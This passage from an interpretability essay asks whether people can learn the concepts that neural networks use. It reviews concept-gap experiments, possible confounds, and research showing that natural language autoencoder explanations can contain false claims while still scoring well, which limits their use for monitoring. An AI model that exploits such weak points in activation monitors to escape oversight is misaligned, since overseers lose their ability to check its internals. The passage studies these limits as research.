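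Two tests used real data. In one, models had to recognise sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines using concepts for positive and negative sentiment, but not for how intense the sentiment was. In the other, they had to tell gulls from terns using concepts for white upper parts and a gull-like shape, but not for a solid wing pattern. In each test, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two, with a p-value of 0.0488. The evidence is modest because this value is barely below the usual threshold of 0.05 and comes from ten rounds of cross-validation with overlapping training data.

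The researchers knew which concepts they had left out, and all of those concepts were familiar to people. The experiments therefore show that the method may detect a gap in a vocabulary, but they do not show what kind of concept would fill it. The method also compares concepts two at a time, so it could miss a concept that is related to a combination of known concepts but not to any one of them. Parisini and colleagues leave such higher-order relations to future work.

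### Other explanations for the results

A storable concept can look too wide for people, and an explanation can look successful when it isn't. At least five things could mislead an experimenter:

- Weak tools may miss a simple structure. Researchers can check this by training a network on a known rule of similar size, such as the grouped panel, and seeing whether their tools recover the groups.
- Poor teaching may hide a concept that people could learn. Kim and colleagues note that even experts from the same school, working on the same project, may prefer different ways of learning, for example through text or pictures. An experiment should try several lessons, and use the same methods to teach a concept that people are known to be able to learn.
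- Too little practice can make an unfamiliar concept look impossible. The lessons should continue until people have stopped improving for a long time.
- Selection can make a network's concepts look easier than they are, as the screens in the chess study may have done. Pierucci and colleagues make a similar point about interpretability in general, which mostly finds familiar concepts partly because it looks for them. Researchers should draw concepts at random from those that affect the network's output, and report every failure.
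- Explanations may persuade people without being faithful.

Recent work on natural language autoencoders shows how hard it is to rule out persuasive but unfaithful explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations in fewer than 500 tokens, and a second to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. That percentage looks like an automatic measure of how faithful a short explanation can be.

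The descriptions contain real information. One described Claude Opus 4.6 as planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activations and used the difference to alter the model, the rhyme changed about half the time. But the descriptions also contained false details, and in some early runs they became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a person could learn anything from the text.

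A forum post, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested this on a smaller model by starting training with deliberately false descriptions. The finished system captured 68 per cent of the variation, compared with 70 per cent after an ordinary start, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. The false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may have been enough to reach that score. A system trained to write only about the end of the passage captured 67 per cent.

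*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar weakness. The true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat fluent versions of itself containing one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent.

More training does not reliably improve descriptions of a model's activations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that more training made the descriptions more useful for predicting what the model would do, but also added more unsupported details. A different training method kept the benefit and limited the unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that scores on all its tests improved early in training, but some later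 got worse.

A better test examines each claim separately. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks whether each of 1,517 claims is true and whether reversing it makes the reconstruction worse. An experiment on human learning needs the same check before the lessons begin, because people could otherwise master an explanation that doesn't describe what the network does.

### Why failures are not a proof

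Repeated failures to teach a concept can still be evidence that people can't store it. Suppose a teaching method works for 80 per cent of concepts that are known to be storable and are similar in size. It would then fail for 20 per cent of such concepts and for every concept that people can't store, so one failure multiplies the odds that a concept isn't storable by five. Ten failures by the same method add much less evidence than ten independent failures, because they may all have the same cause. Even independent failures don't rule out that people could learn the concept through a term nobody has tried.

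To rule out untried explanations, researchers need a *lower bound*, a proof that every explanation of a certain kind must exceed some size. For 12 switches, a computer can produce one. For each of the 495 ways to choose four switches, it makes a table with a row for each of their 16 settings and a column for each of the 256 settings of the other eight. Each cell records whether the lamp lights. A yes-or-no summary can replace the four switches only if the table has at most two different rows. If every table has more than two, no division of the switches into groups of four with yes-or-no summaries can reproduce the rule.

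Even this proof covers only one kind of explanation. Suppose all 66 links on the ungrouped panel equal 1. The grand total then depends only on how many switches are on, and the lamp lights if that number is at most four or at least eight. Every table has five different rows, one for each number of switches that can be on in a group of four. Yes-or-no summaries therefore fail, but a person can still apply the rule by counting the switches that are on.

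To prove that a concept is irreducibly wide, someone would have to show that people couldn't reduce it using counting, any other term they could learn, or any procedure they could finish in a lifetime. Nobody has proved this for any concept found in a trained network.
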